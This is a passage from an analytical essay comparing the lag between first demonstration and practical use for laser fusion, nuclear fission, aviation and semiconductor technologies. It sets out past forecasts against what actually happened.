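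Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, said the result put the world "on the precipice of a future no longer reliant on fossil fuels". Livermore's director, Kim Budil, called ignition "a first step". The US Department of Energy's *Basic Research Needs Workshop on Inertial Fusion Energy* reprints both remarks.

The shot was also hard to repeat. In Rev's *Nuclear Fusion Breakthrough Panel Discussion Transcript* (2022), Livermore's scientists recall trying three or four times to reproduce the August 2021 result and failing, mainly because they couldn't make another capsule with so few flaws. For December 2022 they chose a thicker capsule, which ignited despite its many flaws. By May 2025 NIF had exceeded a gain of 1 in eight shots, with gains from 1.26 to 4.13. The highest gain came on April 7, 2025, when 2.08 MJ of laser energy yielded 8.6 MJ. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory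 (2026) describes that shot as a retest of a design that had yielded 5 MJ in February, and attributes the increase to a better target and better laser delivery.

The record still stood in early 2026, but NIF had temporarily cut its maximum laser energy to 1.9 MJ, less than the December 2022 shot used. Brunton (2026) reported in *National Ignition Facility Update* that debris had damaged the laser's final optics and that late maintenance funding had kept staff from dealing with the risk in time. An upgrade to 2.6 MJ should begin operating in 2032 and bring yields above 30 MJ. That would be a gain of about 12, still too low for a plant to power itself. NNSA (2026), the agency that runs the US nuclear weapons programme, approved the upgrade for work on the weapons stockpile.

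### Between the shot and a power plant

Ma, who leads Livermore's work on fusion energy, sketched a laser-fusion plant that would send one gigawatt to the grid, about as much as a large nuclear reactor.

| | NIF | Ma's example plant |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific gain | 1.5 (December 2022), 4.13 (April 2025) | about 65 |
| Fusion energy per shot | 3.15 MJ, later 8.6 MJ | 200 MJ |
| Firing rate | single shots | 12.5 a second |
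| Laser light per unit of electricity | about 0.7% | about 15% |
| Fuel capsules | seven months to make one | about a million a day |

The plant would fire 12.5 shots a second, so in two-thirds of a second it would match the number NIF fired above breakeven in its first 28 months. At Ma's target price of 25 to 50 cents each, the capsules alone would cost $11 to $23 for each megawatt-hour sold. The plant would also have to shoot each capsule into the chamber at 50 to 200 metres a second and track it to within 25 millionths of a metre. Its walls would have to survive years of neutron bombardment and breed tritium, which barely exists in nature.

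Some of these gaps are easier to close than they look. NIF's designers wanted as much laser energy as possible and didn't need efficiency, and Ma told the 2022 panel that newer lasers reach around 20% efficiency. With NIF's laser, a plant would need a gain of roughly 365 just to run itself. With a 15% efficient laser, the formula gives a required gain of 15.7, in line with Ma's estimate of 15 to 16.

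Other gaps had received hardly any work. The Department of Energy's workshop rated five approaches to this kind of fusion on seven critical requirements, using a scale from 1 (researchers have observed the basic principles) to 9 (a working plant). Ignition and high gain rated 4 for NIF's approach. Mass production of targets rated 2, and chamber walls rated 1 for all five approaches. No rating reached 5, the level at which engineers have tested a component under realistic conditions. Anyone who read those ratings in December 2022 would have put q, the chance that ignition was the last hurdle, close to zero.

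The hurdles were tackled one after another partly because of government policy. In 1979 the US government decided that a separate civilian programme for this kind of fusion should wait for scientific breakeven. In 2013 the National Academies, which advise the government, likewise recommended starting a national energy programme once somebody achieved ignition. Planners had reasons not to spend money on chamber walls for a reaction that might never work, but their choice meant that much of the remaining work would start only after the most famous hurdle was cleared.

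### Seventy years of forecasts

In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted at a United Nations conference that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades. In *From KMS Fusion to HB11 Energy and Xcimer Energy*, Mehlhorn (2024), who has worked in the field for nearly fifty years, compares several later forecasts for laser fusion with what happened.

| Forecast made | What forecasters expected | What happened |
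|---|---|---|
| 1955, Bhabha | control of fusion energy by about 1975 | first scientific gain above 1 in 2022 |
| 1960s, Livermore's leaders | laser breakeven by 1973 | 2022 |
| 1974, KMS Fusion, a private company | grid electricity within 10 years | the company closed in 1993 |
| 1976, US government plan | a demonstration plant between 1990 and 2005, depending on funding | no plant, and much less funding |
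| 2002, US advisory committee | a demonstration plant within 35 years, given more money | Congress did not provide the money |
| 2009, Livermore | ignition at NIF within two years | 2022 |

Fusion's supporters often blame a lack of money for its delays, and the 1976 plan offers some support for this view. Its schedules ranged from a demonstration plant in 1990 with the largest useful effort to no plant at all if budgets stayed low. Budgets did stay low, so the faster schedules were never tested. The same is true of the 2002 forecast.

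Funding explains the errors in the laser forecasts less well. John Nuckolls, who conceived Livermore's method in the early 1960s, thought ignition would take about 1,000 joules of laser energy. It took two million, as Budil recalled in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026). Mehlhorn attributes the early optimism to sparse data and to one-dimensional simulations that left out important physics. KMS Fusion detected fusion neutrons in 1974, but its targets did not scale up.

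NIF is the cleanest test, because the government had already built the machine and paid for a campaign to reach ignition. According to Physics Today's *Lawrence Livermore claims a milestone in laser fusion*, NIF opened in 2009, five years late, with its scientists confident of ignition within two years. They missed that target by more than a decade. Hurricane (2023), the chief scientist of Livermore's laser-fusion programme, says in *Lessons from fusion ignition and the implications for fusion energy science* that keeping the capsule stable, symmetrical and highly compressed all proved harder than expected. Researchers had known about these problems but could not measure their severity until they had a big enough laser.

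Pessimists have been wrong too. In 2016 the agency that funds NIF doubted that the facility could ever ignite a target, but NIF did so six years later.

### The position in late 2026

The next attempt at net energy will probably be SPARC, a compact tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building in Massachusetts. Wurzel and Hsu's 2025 update gives 2027 as its projected date, later than in their original paper. *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), an August post on the company's blog, still described SPARC as the machine that would be next after NIF. In July, Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) announced another $1 billion from investors, bringing its total to $4 billion. The money also supports work on a commercial plant in Virginia (Proctor, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*), which the company has said it wants to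 run in the early 2030s.

If SPARC works, it will be better evidence about fusion power than NIF's result was, even at a lower scientific gain. Its original goal was to release twice as much fusion energy as its fuel absorbs, which would mean a wall-plug gain of about 1.3 at the efficiencies Wurzel and Hsu give as typical for magnetic machines. NIF's best shot reached about 0.03, assuming it drew as much electricity as the 2022 shot. Wurzel and Hsu proposed in advance that a wall-plug gain of 1 should count as fusion's "Kitty Hawk moment", after the Wright brothers' first flights. But SPARC won't generate electricity, and a power plant would still have to breed its tritium, protect its walls and run reliably for years.

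Other companies have promised more. Helion, which uses a different magnetic method, agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028. Specialists' schedules are slower. Ma's 2023 roadmap put the first pilot plants for laser fusion between 2030 and 2040, and Mehlhorn wrote of pilot plants producing electricity in 2035 to 2040. Mehlhorn, who advises two private fusion companies and so has no obvious reason to talk the industry down, warned that many people at the new companies are newcomers who don't know the field's history. His experience is mostly with lasers, and neither he nor Ma was assessing Helion's machine. Still, to meet a 2028 date, a company would have to go straight from experiments to selling power, in a field where nobody has yet generated net electricity.

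### Why fission was different

On December 2, 1942, Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago started the first controlled nuclear chain reaction, in a stack of graphite and uranium. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. The reaction sustains itself once each generation of neutrons produces at least as many in the next. The stack gave off only half a watt. The United States tested an atomic bomb two years and seven months later, on July 16, 1945. A small Soviet reactor at Obninsk began supplying a grid in June 1954, and Britain opened the much larger Calder Hall in 1956.

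This milestone was so informative mainly because a chain reaction needs no outside heating, so once it sustains itself, gain is no longer an issue. Getting more power from a reactor then depends largely on size, cooling and shielding. Fermi's team also understood the threshold well enough to predict, from neutron counts taken as the stack grew, which layer would start the reaction. NIF's designers mispredicted their 2021 shot by a factor of two, even with modern supercomputers.

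Some scientific unknowns remained. In 1944 physicists found that plutonium made in reactors gave off too many stray neutrons for the simple bomb design they had planned, so they had to develop a harder one. That September the first large reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, shut down within hours of reaching power because a form of xenon produced by fission was absorbing its neutrons. Engineers solved this by loading extra fuel into spare channels that the builders had added as a precaution.

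Either problem could have delayed a poorer project by years. The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the bomb, spent about $2 billion and pursued uranium and plutonium in parallel, with more than one method of enriching the uranium, so a failure on one route did not stop the others. Its customer also cared little about cost and needed only a few devices, each of which had to work once. Power stations relied on the same chain reaction but had to run for years and compete with coal, and they took more than four times as long to arrive as the bomb.

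NIF's result shows a similar split. The facility's main purpose is weapons research, and the result was useful for that soon. The December 2022 shot itself exposed samples of weapons materials to the burst of neutrons, and by early 2026 Livermore had used an ignition shot to help certify a new warhead. Weapons scientists also want higher yields, but they can learn a lot from one good shot.

Fission probably also misled the people who forecast fusion. By 1955 they had watched fission go from a bomb to a power plant in nine years, and the United States had tested its first full-scale hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusion, in 1952. That bomb uses a fission bomb to heat and compress its fuel. A power plant can't do this, and researchers using lasers didn't find another way that worked until 2022.

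## From first success to useful performance: aviation

Wurzel and Hsu named the fusion milestone they are waiting for after Kitty Hawk, the North Carolina village near where Orville and Wilbur Wright made the first powered flights in December 1903. Useful aviation came two years, three decades or more than five decades later, depending on what counts as useful.

### From 12 seconds to the jet airliner

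On December 17, 1903, Orville Wright flew for 12 seconds and covered 120 feet. The brothers made three more flights that day, and the longest, Wilbur's, covered 852 feet in 59 seconds. Then a gust overturned and wrecked the aircraft. Invention & Technology's *How The Airplane Learned To Fly* calls the aircraft possibly the worst aeroplane ever to fly.

Over the next two years, the Wrights made 154 flights at Huffman Prairie, a pasture near their home in Dayton, Ohio. On October 5, 1905, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, Wilbur circled the field 30 times in 39.5 minutes, covered more than 24 miles and landed only when he ran out of fuel. He flew about 150 times as far as the best flight at Kitty Hawk 22 months earlier.

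Hardly anyone knew about the 24-mile flight. The brothers feared that rivals would copy the design before they had a contract, and the flight log in *Wilbur & Orville Wright* (Renstrom, 2003) has no entries between 1905 and 1908. Three weeks after the flight, a US Army board told them it would do nothing until someone produced a machine that could fly level with an operator on board. In a letter to Octave Chanute on January 27, 1908, Wilbur Wright explained that the real difficulty had been convincing army officials that an aeroplane could be practical (Wright, 1908).

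Wilbur convinced doubters in August 1908 by flying in public near Le Mans, France. His first flight there lasted less than two minutes, far shorter than his best in 1905, but a crowd saw it. Scientific American wrote that the main value of that year's flights was in "dispelling all doubt" that the machine worked. *Pushing the Envelope* lists the records he set that autumn, and on December 31 he stayed up for two hours and twenty minutes. Flying was still dangerous. In September, Orville had crashed near Washington, and his passenger, an army lieutenant, died.

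The first scheduled airline to use aeroplanes opened on January 1, 1914, between St. Petersburg and Tampa in Florida. It carried one passenger at a time across the bay in about 23 minutes and closed after four months. For the next two decades, most American airlines depended on government contracts to carry mail. The president of American Airlines considered the Douglas DC-3, which entered service in 1936 with 21 seats, the first aircraft that could make money from passengers alone. The British de Havilland Comet began the first jet service in May 1952, but two Comets broke up in the air in 1954 because of metal fatigue, and the authorities grounded the rest. Lasting jet services across the Atlantic began in October 1958 with a redesigned Comet and the Boeing 707.

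| End point | Date | Years after the first flight |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled flight for over half an hour | October 1905 | 2 |
| Public proof | August 1908 | 5 |
| First scheduled aeroplane airline | January 1914 | 10 |
| Airliner that could profit from passengers alone | June 1936 | 32 |
| First jet airliner service | May 1952 | 48 |
| Transatlantic jet service | October 1958 | 55 |

*AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity* (Ben-Ishai, Dean and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Google executives, puts the lag at half a century because it counts to when commercial flying became widely available. Counting to the first airline would give ten years, which is just as correct. The starting date is also open to choice. In 1896 Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, flew an unpiloted steam-powered model for three-quarters of a mile, and counting from that flight would add seven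 years to every figure in the table.

### Forecasts before and after 1903

In October 1903, ten weeks before the first flight, a *New York Times* editorial guessed that a working flying machine might take between one million and ten million years. The astronomer Simon Newcomb wrote the same month that the weight of a pilot might be an insurmountable obstacle. H. G. Wells came closer in 1901, when he predicted that a successful aeroplane would very probably fly before 1950.

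Wilbur Wright had also been too pessimistic. In November 1908 he told a French flying club that he had predicted to Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years, and that the shock of being wrong had kept him from making predictions ever since. In another version, quoted by Mississippi State University, he said it would not happen in the brothers' lifetime. Orville later remembered the figure as a thousand years. All three versions date from after the brothers had flown, so nobody can score the forecast exactly.

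Wilbur had made that forecast at a low point. The brothers' 1901 glider had produced much less lift than the published figures led them to expect. That winter they tested small wings in a home-made wind tunnel and worked out better figures, and their 1902 glider flew well. By December 1902 Wilbur was planning a larger machine and wrote that, if all went well, the next step would be to add a motor. This second forecast was correct, and he had based it on a series of measured results.

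The first powered flight was much less helpful for forecasting what aeroplanes would be used for. Octave Chanute, an engineer who had advised the Wrights since 1900, knew of their success when he gave a paper on aviation thirteen days later. In the version printed in Popular Science Monthly (1904), he expected military use first, then sport and special mail deliveries. He was right about military use, but he also wrote that flying machines "are not to be thought of as commercial carriers".

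Chanute reasoned from how weight and wing area grow with size. Doubling every dimension of an aircraft multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four, so each square foot of wing must hold up twice the weight. Lift per square foot rises with the square of speed, so the larger aircraft has to fly about 41% faster, which takes a more powerful engine. Chanute saw that higher speeds would help but thought the engine and fuel would leave little capacity for a load.

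Chanute's reasoning was sound for the engines he knew. The Wrights' 1903 engine weighed about 15 pounds per horsepower, and by 1940 a good aircraft engine weighed about 1.1. The DC-3 could therefore carry roughly ten times as much power for its weight as Chanute had allowed, and each square foot of its wing held up about 25 pounds, compared with 1.5 on the 1903 machine. Chanute would have needed to predict thirty years of engine development to forecast the DC-3, and a 12-second flight gave him no information about that.

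Wilbur Wright's forecasts were little better. In March 1909 he told an Illinois newspaper that no "airship" would ever fly from New York to Paris, because no motor could run for the necessary four days, and that the airship would never be a load-carrier. Smithsonian Education's *Flight's Future* reprints the remark. He probably meant aeroplanes, although some readers think he meant gas-filled airships. He also complained about finding winds for soaring, which a gas-filled craft doesn't need, and four days implies a speed of under 40 miles an hour, close to that of his own aeroplane. Charles Lindbergh flew from New York to Paris in 33 and a half hours in 1927.

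Wilbur Wright's most accurate long-range forecast was about customers he had been negotiating with. In another letter to Chanute, on January 16, 1908, he predicted that governments would each spend many times $200,000 on flying machines within fifteen years. The First World War made that a large underestimate.

Once the public believed in flight, opinion swung from doubt to optimism. Smithsonian Magazine's *I Have Today Seen Wilbur Wright and His Great White Bird* quotes Wilbur telling his brother that the world was now "ready to believe that we can do everything". In 1914 the aviator Claude Grahame-White and a co-author predicted that within twenty years aircraft would carry hundreds of passengers from London to New York in under twenty hours, but in 1934 no airline was carrying passengers across the Atlantic by aeroplane. Pessimists were just as wrong. In June 1913 the managing editor of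 *Scientific American* doubted that an aeroplane would ever carry more than seven passengers, but the following February Igor Sikorsky took up sixteen people in Russia.

People who collect old predictions prefer the foolish ones, so these examples probably exaggerate how bad forecasting was. But they include predictions by the Wrights and Chanute, who knew more about aeroplanes than almost anybody. By 1908 the demonstrations had shown that people could fly, but experts still disagreed about whether and when aeroplanes would matter commercially.

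### A poor first version, then rapid improvement

The increase from 852 feet to 24 miles fits a general pattern. In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, a 2022 post for the research group AI Impacts, Korzekwa observed that the first version of a major technology almost always has very little practical value, and that improvement is then very quick. For example, the first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable failed after three weeks.

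Korzekwa's explanation is that inventors sacrifice everything else to do something for the first time. The first version therefore leaves many easy improvements undone, and a working device makes them easier to find. He considers the first nuclear weapon the clearest exception, because wartime secrecy and scarce materials forced the Manhattan Project to solve many practical problems before its first test.

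The Wrights' progress up to 1905 fits both halves of the pattern, but speed fits less well. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, which relies on an unverified Wikipedia list, found that the record rose by an average of 16 miles an hour each year until the mid-1950s, then by 129 miles an hour each year until 1965. The fastest gains came half a century after the first aeroplane, once designers had jet and rocket engines.

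A measured quantity can also improve rapidly long before the technology is useful. In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in a converted bomber, at 106 knots. This was about four times the speed of the best ocean liners, and AI Impacts calculates that the increase equalled 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. But the bomber carried only two men and crash-landed in an Irish bog. Regular passenger flights by aeroplane across the North Atlantic began twenty years later.

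Korzekwa estimated a roughly 50% chance that at least one of his patterns is mostly wrong. He also drew his examples mainly from technologies that succeeded, so they can't show how often a poor first version stays poor, or improves quickly and then loses to something else. Airships, for example, improved quickly and then lost to aeroplanes. They were well ahead when the Wrights first flew. Alberto Santos-Dumont had flown one seven miles around Paris in half an hour in 1901, and by 1903 the Lebaudy brothers' airship had reportedly reached 24 miles an hour many times. Airships carried paying passengers across the Atlantic before aeroplanes did, but the business collapsed after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937.

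Chanute, who was wrong about large aeroplanes, correctly judged that airships were close to their maximum possible speed and that aeroplanes would eventually be much faster. He compared how much each could still improve, which was more informative than comparing their performance in 1903.

### The jet engine

Frank Whittle first ran his jet engine in England in April 1937, and Hans von Ohain ran one in Germany the same year. Whittle's engine sped up out of control on its first run and kept running after he shut off the fuel, because some had pooled inside. A German aircraft made the first jet flight in August 1939, and jets entered combat on both sides in the summer of 1944, seven years after the first test runs.

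Experts had underrated the jet engine. In June 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that a gas turbine (the type of engine Whittle had built) made from existing materials could hardly be light enough for an aircraft. A jet had secretly flown in Germany ten months earlier.

As with fission, war created a customer that wanted performance and would tolerate almost any other shortcoming. The engines of Germany's Me 262 fighter lasted only about 10 to 25 hours, which was acceptable for intercepting bombers. Airlines needed engines that ran for thousands of hours and cabins that could withstand repeated pressurisation, which the cabins of the first Comets could not. Counting from 1937, jets took seven years to reach combat, 15 to reach an airline and 21 to establish themselves on transatlantic routes.

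### Concorde

Supersonic airliners worked but were never widely adopted. The Anglo-French Concorde first flew on March 2, 1969, entered service in January 1976 and carried its last paying passengers in October 2003. It flew at about twice the speed of sound and cut the trip from London to New York from about seven hours to three and a half. After its first flight, Julian Amery, a former British aviation minister, said that no major airline would be able to do without it. Only the national airlines of Britain and France bought it, and they operated 14 in total. The Soviet Tu-144, which first flew two months before Concorde, carried passengers for only seven months.

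The Boeing 747, a much larger subsonic aircraft, first flew three weeks before Concorde. An airline's hourly costs for crew and the aircraft itself are roughly the same however many people are on board. Multiplying seats by speed gives the seat-miles an aircraft produces in an hour, and the more it produces, the lower those costs are per seat-mile. The figures below are approximate.

| Aircraft | Start of service | Seats | Cruising speed (mph) | Seat-miles an hour |
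|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida airline's flying boat | 1914 | 1 | 64 | 64 |
| DC-3 | 1936 | 21 | 185 | 3,900 |
| Comet 1 | 1952 | 36 | 460 | 17,000 |
| Boeing 707 | 1958 | 110 | 570 | 63,000 |
| Boeing 747 | 1970 | 360 | 560 | 202,000 |
| Concorde | 1976 | 100 | 1,350 | 135,000 |

The DC-3 and the 707 beat the aircraft they replaced on both speed and cost, so airlines had no reason to keep the older planes. Concorde's only advantage was speed. Flying faster than sound creates shock waves, which add drag, and Concorde got about seven pounds of lift for each pound of drag, compared with about seventeen for a 747. It burned roughly four times as much fuel per passenger, and its first flight came four years before the 1973 oil crisis.

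Demand was limited too. Concorde's range was just enough for the Atlantic and too short for the Pacific, and the United States banned civil supersonic flights over land in 1973 because of the noise. In later years British Airways made an operating profit because enough rich travellers would pay its high fares, but only after the two governments had absorbed the development cost. No airline could have filled hundreds of Concordes at those fares.

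Supersonic travel may still return. Boom Supersonic, an American company, flew a small demonstrator past the speed of sound in January 2025. If the company brings supersonic travel back, the lag for supersonic airliners may turn out to be sixty or seventy years, but until then nobody can tell a very long lag from a failure.

The Boeing 747 and Concorde both made successful first flights in 1969, and Concorde's was the more spectacular. The airlines' contracts were a better guide to which aircraft would be widely adopted. Pan American had ordered 25 Boeing 747s in April 1966, before either aircraft had flown, but it held only options on Concorde and gave them up in January 1973.

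## From a working device to volume manufacture: semiconductors

Concorde's builders could inspect each aircraft and correct its faults before it flew. A modern chip contains billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do its computing, so chipmakers can't repair them one at a time. A factory also has to make millions of nearly identical chips at a price customers will pay.

### Yield, cost and existing factories

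The yield is the share of a factory's chips that work. If each part works with probability p, independently of the others, and a chip needs all N of its parts, then

yield = p^N

Suppose each part of a circuit has a 99.9% chance of working, which would be an excellent result in a laboratory. A circuit with 10 parts then works 99% of the time, one with 1,000 parts works 37% of the time, and one with 10,000 parts works about once in 22,000 tries. For half of all chips with a billion transistors to work, no more than about one transistor in 1.4 billion can fail. Real defects cluster and designers add spare parts, so the true requirement is looser, but a single working device still can't show whether failures are rare enough.

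Yield largely determines cost. Chipmakers build many chips at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, so

cost per working chip = cost of the wafer / (chips per wafer × yield)

If a wafer of 500 chips costs $5,000 to process, each working chip costs about $11 at a yield of 90% and $100 at a yield of 10%.

A new device also has to suit the factories that companies already own. By the 1990s the industry had organised itself around one design, the metal-oxide-semiconductor (MOS) transistor. O'Reagan and Fleming (2018), in *The FinFET Breakthrough and Networks of Innovation in the Semiconductor Industry, 1980–2005*, explain that replacing it would have required new manufacturing methods, equipment and training throughout the industry. In 1997 a vice president of IBM's research division thought the world's chipmakers were unlikely to make those changes for any successor.

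### Three devices that succeeded

The lag from first demonstration to first commercial product has varied widely, even within this one industry.

| Technology | First demonstration | First commercial product | Lag in years | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | about 1960 |
| Integrated circuit | 1958 | 1964 | 6 | about 1970 |
| FinFET | 1989 | 2012 | 23 | mid-2010s |
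| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 1986 | 2019 | 33 | early 2020s |

Bell Laboratories demonstrated the transistor in December 1947, and the first commercial product to use one, a Sonotone hearing aid, went on sale in December 1952. The Computer History Museum's *Inventing the Transistor* notes that transistors still cost more than vacuum tubes, the devices they replaced. Hearing aid users would pay extra for a small device that ran on a battery. By 1960 most new computers used transistors.

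In 1958, Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built the first integrated circuit, a device that combines several components in one piece of semiconductor. He wired the components together by hand. The next year the US Navy paid for 64 copies of a custom version at $1,000 each, to test for a missile's guidance system. According to *Silicon Chips Take Man to the Moon*, the copies arrived in 1962, too late for the project. Fairchild Semiconductor's rival design suited mass production much better, because the factory laid down the wiring as a thin metal film on the chip.

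Early integrated circuits were expensive, and again the first customers cared more about size and power than price. The guidance computers for the Apollo spacecraft used 200,000 of them at $20 to $30 each, according to the museum's *1962*. NASA estimates that by 1963 the Apollo computers had used about 60% of the world's supply. By 1965 the Minuteman II missile had overtaken Apollo as the largest customer. The first commercial product to use integrated circuits was another hearing aid, in 1964.

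In a flat transistor, a gate above the silicon switches the current on and off, but more current leaks past the gate as the transistor shrinks. In a FinFET, the channel that carries the current stands up as a thin fin, so the gate can control it from both sides. Hitachi researchers demonstrated the idea in 1989. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, took it up in 1997 with military research money, and in 1999 reported a working version, which they named the FinFET.

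In 2000 the Berkeley team estimated that high-volume production would take about ten years (Rhodes, 2011, *Radical new Intel transistor based on UC Berkeley's FinFET*). Intel announced its version of the transistor in May 2011, planned volume production by the end of that year and began selling the chips in 2012, so the estimate was only a year or two too early.

The team probably did so well because they could see when the industry would need their device. Chipmakers were shrinking flat transistors at a steady pace, and engineers knew roughly at what size the flat design would stop working. The FinFET was also still a silicon MOS transistor, so existing factories could adapt to it. The 1989 demonstration would have been a much worse guide, because adding ten years to it gives 1999, at least twelve years too early.

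### Extreme-ultraviolet lithography

Lithography prints a chip's circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive chemicals. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. The industry's standard deep-ultraviolet machines came to use a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres.

Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese company NTT made the first EUV images in the mid-1980s. When he presented them in 1986, the audience seemed unwilling to believe him, according to *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024). The same year, reviewers for the US government rated a similar proposal from Bell Laboratories extremely poorly. They thought silicon chips would never need features as small as 100 nanometres. In 1990 Bell Laboratories printed features of 50 nanometres.

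Both groups used synchrotrons, as Naulleau (2019) notes in *EUV Lithography*. These are large particle accelerators that happen to produce the right light, and no chipmaker uses one for production. The early demonstrations therefore avoided what turned out to be the hardest problem. The obstacles came roughly in this order:

1. Mirrors, from the 1980s. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off almost flawless mirrors.
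2. A complete machine, from 1997 to 2004. A consortium led by Intel, EUV LLC, paid US national laboratories $250 million and delivered a prototype.
3. Masks, chemicals and durability, in the mid-2000s. Manufacturers still lacked masks without defects, chemicals that could resolve fine enough lines and mirrors that lasted.
4. The light source, which was the last major hurdle after 2010, although engineers had worked on it since the 1980s.

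A modern source fires lasers at 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, and the hot tin gives off EUV light. The source's power determines how many wafers a machine can print in an hour. The ERC Association's *EUV ERC Industry Partner Achieves Milestone in EUV Lithography* reports a power of about 25 watts in 2012 and 250 watts in July 2017, which was enough for 125 wafers an hour.

This tenfold gap separated a working machine from a useful one. Suppose a machine costs $120 million, the price of an early model in 2010, and runs 80% of the time for five years. At 125 wafers an hour, it adds about $27 to the cost of a wafer for each layer it prints. At a tenth of that speed it adds about $270, and an advanced chip needs several such layers.

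ASML, the Dutch company that now makes every EUV machine, and its competitors missed one date after another. VerWey's history includes these:

| Forecast made | What forecasters expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1990s, industry roadmap | a new kind of lithography ready for volume manufacture by 2005 | chipmakers extended the old kind, and EUV entered volume manufacture in 2019 |
| Late 1990s, EUV LLC | a machine ready for factories in 2004 | ASML shipped its first prototypes in 2006 |
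| Mid-2000s, ASML, Nikon and Canon | production-ready machines by 2009 | ASML shipped its first production machine in 2013, after the other two had given up |

Sceptics were also wrong. In 2005 a keynote speaker predicted that nobody would ever "print a wafer for profit with EUV". In 2013, when light sources had reached 40 to 55 watts, the lithography consultant Chris Mack worried that EUV might be too late to succeed, according to Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography has yet to find its way into the fab*.

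Part of the delay was due to weak demand. Engineers kept finding ways to print smaller features with deep-ultraviolet light by exposing the same layer several times. This is slow (ASML estimates 34 lithography steps for a job that takes nine with EUV), but it worked well enough to make EUV less urgent. A shortage of cash at ASML also contributed, so in 2012 its three biggest customers bought shares and paid for more research. Intel committed $4 billion, and Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC committed $1 billion each.

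### Devices that worked but did not take over

In 1997 a task force of SEMATECH, an American industry consortium, judged EUV the least likely of four methods to succeed. Companies abandoned the other three, which used X-rays, electrons and ions, and EUV succeeded. The four methods are a useful sample because the task force drew up its list before anybody knew the outcome.

Established technology also keeps improving while a new device is in development. Suppose the new device is L times better than its rival when it is demonstrated, the rival doubles in performance every d years, and the new device does not improve. The lead disappears after d × log₂ L years. A fourfold lead over a rival that doubles every two years lasts four years. To keep its lead for ten years against the same rival, the device would need to start 32 times better or improve during development.

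Bubble memory reached mass production but could not compete with disks and silicon memory. It stored data as tiny magnetised spots in a thin film, kept the data without power and had no moving parts. Andrew Bobeck and colleagues at Bell Laboratories had the idea in 1966, and newspapers announced it in August 1969. Most large chipmakers started development projects, and the Computer History Museum's *Innovative Ideas & Stepping Stones Part I* puts total research spending at about $1 billion. Nyce (2023) recounts in *First Use of Bubble Memory in Computers* that early production runs had low yields and poor reliability. Manufacturers mostly solved these problems, but the materials remained costly, and by then disks and silicon memory had improved too much. Texas Instruments, the first big company to mass-produce bubble memory, gave it up in 1981 after investing more than $50 million.

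IBM's Josephson computer never reached production. Its switches were Josephson junctions, each made of two superconductors (materials that lose all electrical resistance when extremely cold) separated by a thin insulating layer. Mody (2016), a historian of technology, dates the proof of concept to 1966, when the IBM researcher Juri Matisoo showed a junction switching in under a billionth of a second. At its peak the programme employed about 125 people and cost $20 million a year, with the US National Security Agency paying a quarter.

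Silicon had a manufacturing advantage from the start because an insulating layer grows on it easily, while a good layer was much harder to make on superconducting metals. In 1980 an IBM committee estimated that a Josephson chip might someday be three to six times as fast as a silicon chip that gave off the same heat. It also found that some switches would occasionally fail to reset, and that silicon had improved more than anyone expected. Later that year 12 of the 15 members of a task force voted to cancel the Josephson project.

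One of the three dissenters, Joseph Logue, blamed bad management, took over the programme for two years and built a pilot production line. A second comparison then found that fixing the noise problems would slow the chips down and that the memory would be hard to shrink. IBM cancelled the programme on September 23, 1983. Japan's government ran its own programme until 1989 and reached the same conclusion, which makes bad management an unlikely explanation. Robert Keyes, an IBM physicist, wrote in 1985 that such limits are hard to see in advance and "must be discovered by expensive experience".

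3D XPoint, a memory that Intel and Micron developed from 2012, got as far as mass production in Utah but still failed commercially. Intel sold it as Optane to good reviews, and it kept its data without power. Micron expected the chips to cost half as much as DRAM, a computer's fast working memory, and five times as much as the flash memory used for storage, according to TechPowerUp's *Micron Abandons 3D XPoint Memory & Looks to Sell Factory* (2021). Few customers needed something in between. Micron was losing $400 million a year on it and withdrew in March 2021, citing "insufficient market validation". Intel began winding down its Optane business in 2022.

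The museum's page *1977* lists eleven memory technologies from the 1960s and 1970s that people soon forgot. Its curators chose them as interesting exhibits, so the list can't be used to estimate a failure rate. One of them, the charge-coupled device, failed as memory but became the light sensor in digital cameras.

### Moore's law and the roadmaps

In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, and he expected this to continue for a decade. In 1975 he revised the doubling period to two years. The industry came to treat this trend, known as Moore's law, as a target, and Mack has called keeping up with it "an act of will".

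The main tool was the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, which grew out of a 1991 White House conference and became international in 1998. Every few years, engineers from competing companies set out the feature sizes they would need over the next fifteen years and listed the problems that nobody yet knew how to solve. Equipment makers need to know when customers will want a machine, because one that arrives too early has no buyers. The roadmap let hundreds of suppliers aim for the same year, and it let chipmakers, universities and governments direct research money to the unsolved problems.

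The 1998 roadmap is a good test because its planners knew of no solutions for anything after 2002. They set targets of 130 nanometres for 2002 and 35 nanometres for 2014. Intel was selling chips from a 130-nanometre process in 2001 and a 32-nanometre process in early 2010. By then the name of a process no longer matched any one dimension on the chip, so the second comparison is rough. Still, the industry reached the 2014 target about four years early, on a forecast made sixteen years ahead. EUV LLC's forecast date for a factory-ready machine was about fifteen years too early, measured against the start of volume manufacture.

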